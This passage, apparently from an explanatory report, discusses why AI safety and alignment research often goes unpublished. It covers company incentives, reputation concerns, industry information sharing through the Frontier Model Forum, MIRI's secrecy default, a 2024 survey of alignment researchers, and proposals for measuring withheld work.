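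The incentives at such a company also differ from those at a university. The same employee said that OpenAI rewards staff more for putting safety measures into products than for writing papers. *On closed-door AI safety research* says that lack of time and improvements too small to seem worth a paper probably explain most unpublished safety work. It also cites a former OpenAI policy researcher, who said that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If that is common, concern for reputation may be suppressing the kind of work that Dai considers most valuable.

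The post compares this with the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues found through interviews that companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Interviewees also worried that shared data could reveal how their companies designed their machine learning models.

Companies may also share results without publishing them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect competitors that were extracting results from their models. A 2025 agreement among the forum's members also covers sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its public description does not make clear whether members must share methods for making models safer.

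### How much alignment research stays private

MIRI is the best-known organization outside the companies to have made secrecy its default because of spillovers. In the debate over Leake's post, one participant said that many people at alignment organizations first share research internally, consider its possible side effects, and then release it in stages. This suggests that partial withholding may be fairly common, but it doesn't show how many results are never fully released.

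The best available survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), measured the attitudes of about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research whenever it has some probability of advancing capabilities, so few of them seem to hold a view as strict as Leake's. But a researcher could reject this rule and still withhold several risky results a year.

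No available source estimates what share of alignment research people withhold because of spillovers, and the figure could be very small or quite large. Even a complete list of unpublished papers would leave out the projects that researchers dropped and the grant applications that funders rejected for this reason. A survey could ask researchers how many results they held back in the past year and why, and ask funders the same about rejected applications. *On closed-door AI safety research* also suggests letting outside auditors see companies' unpublished safety work under confidentiality agreements.
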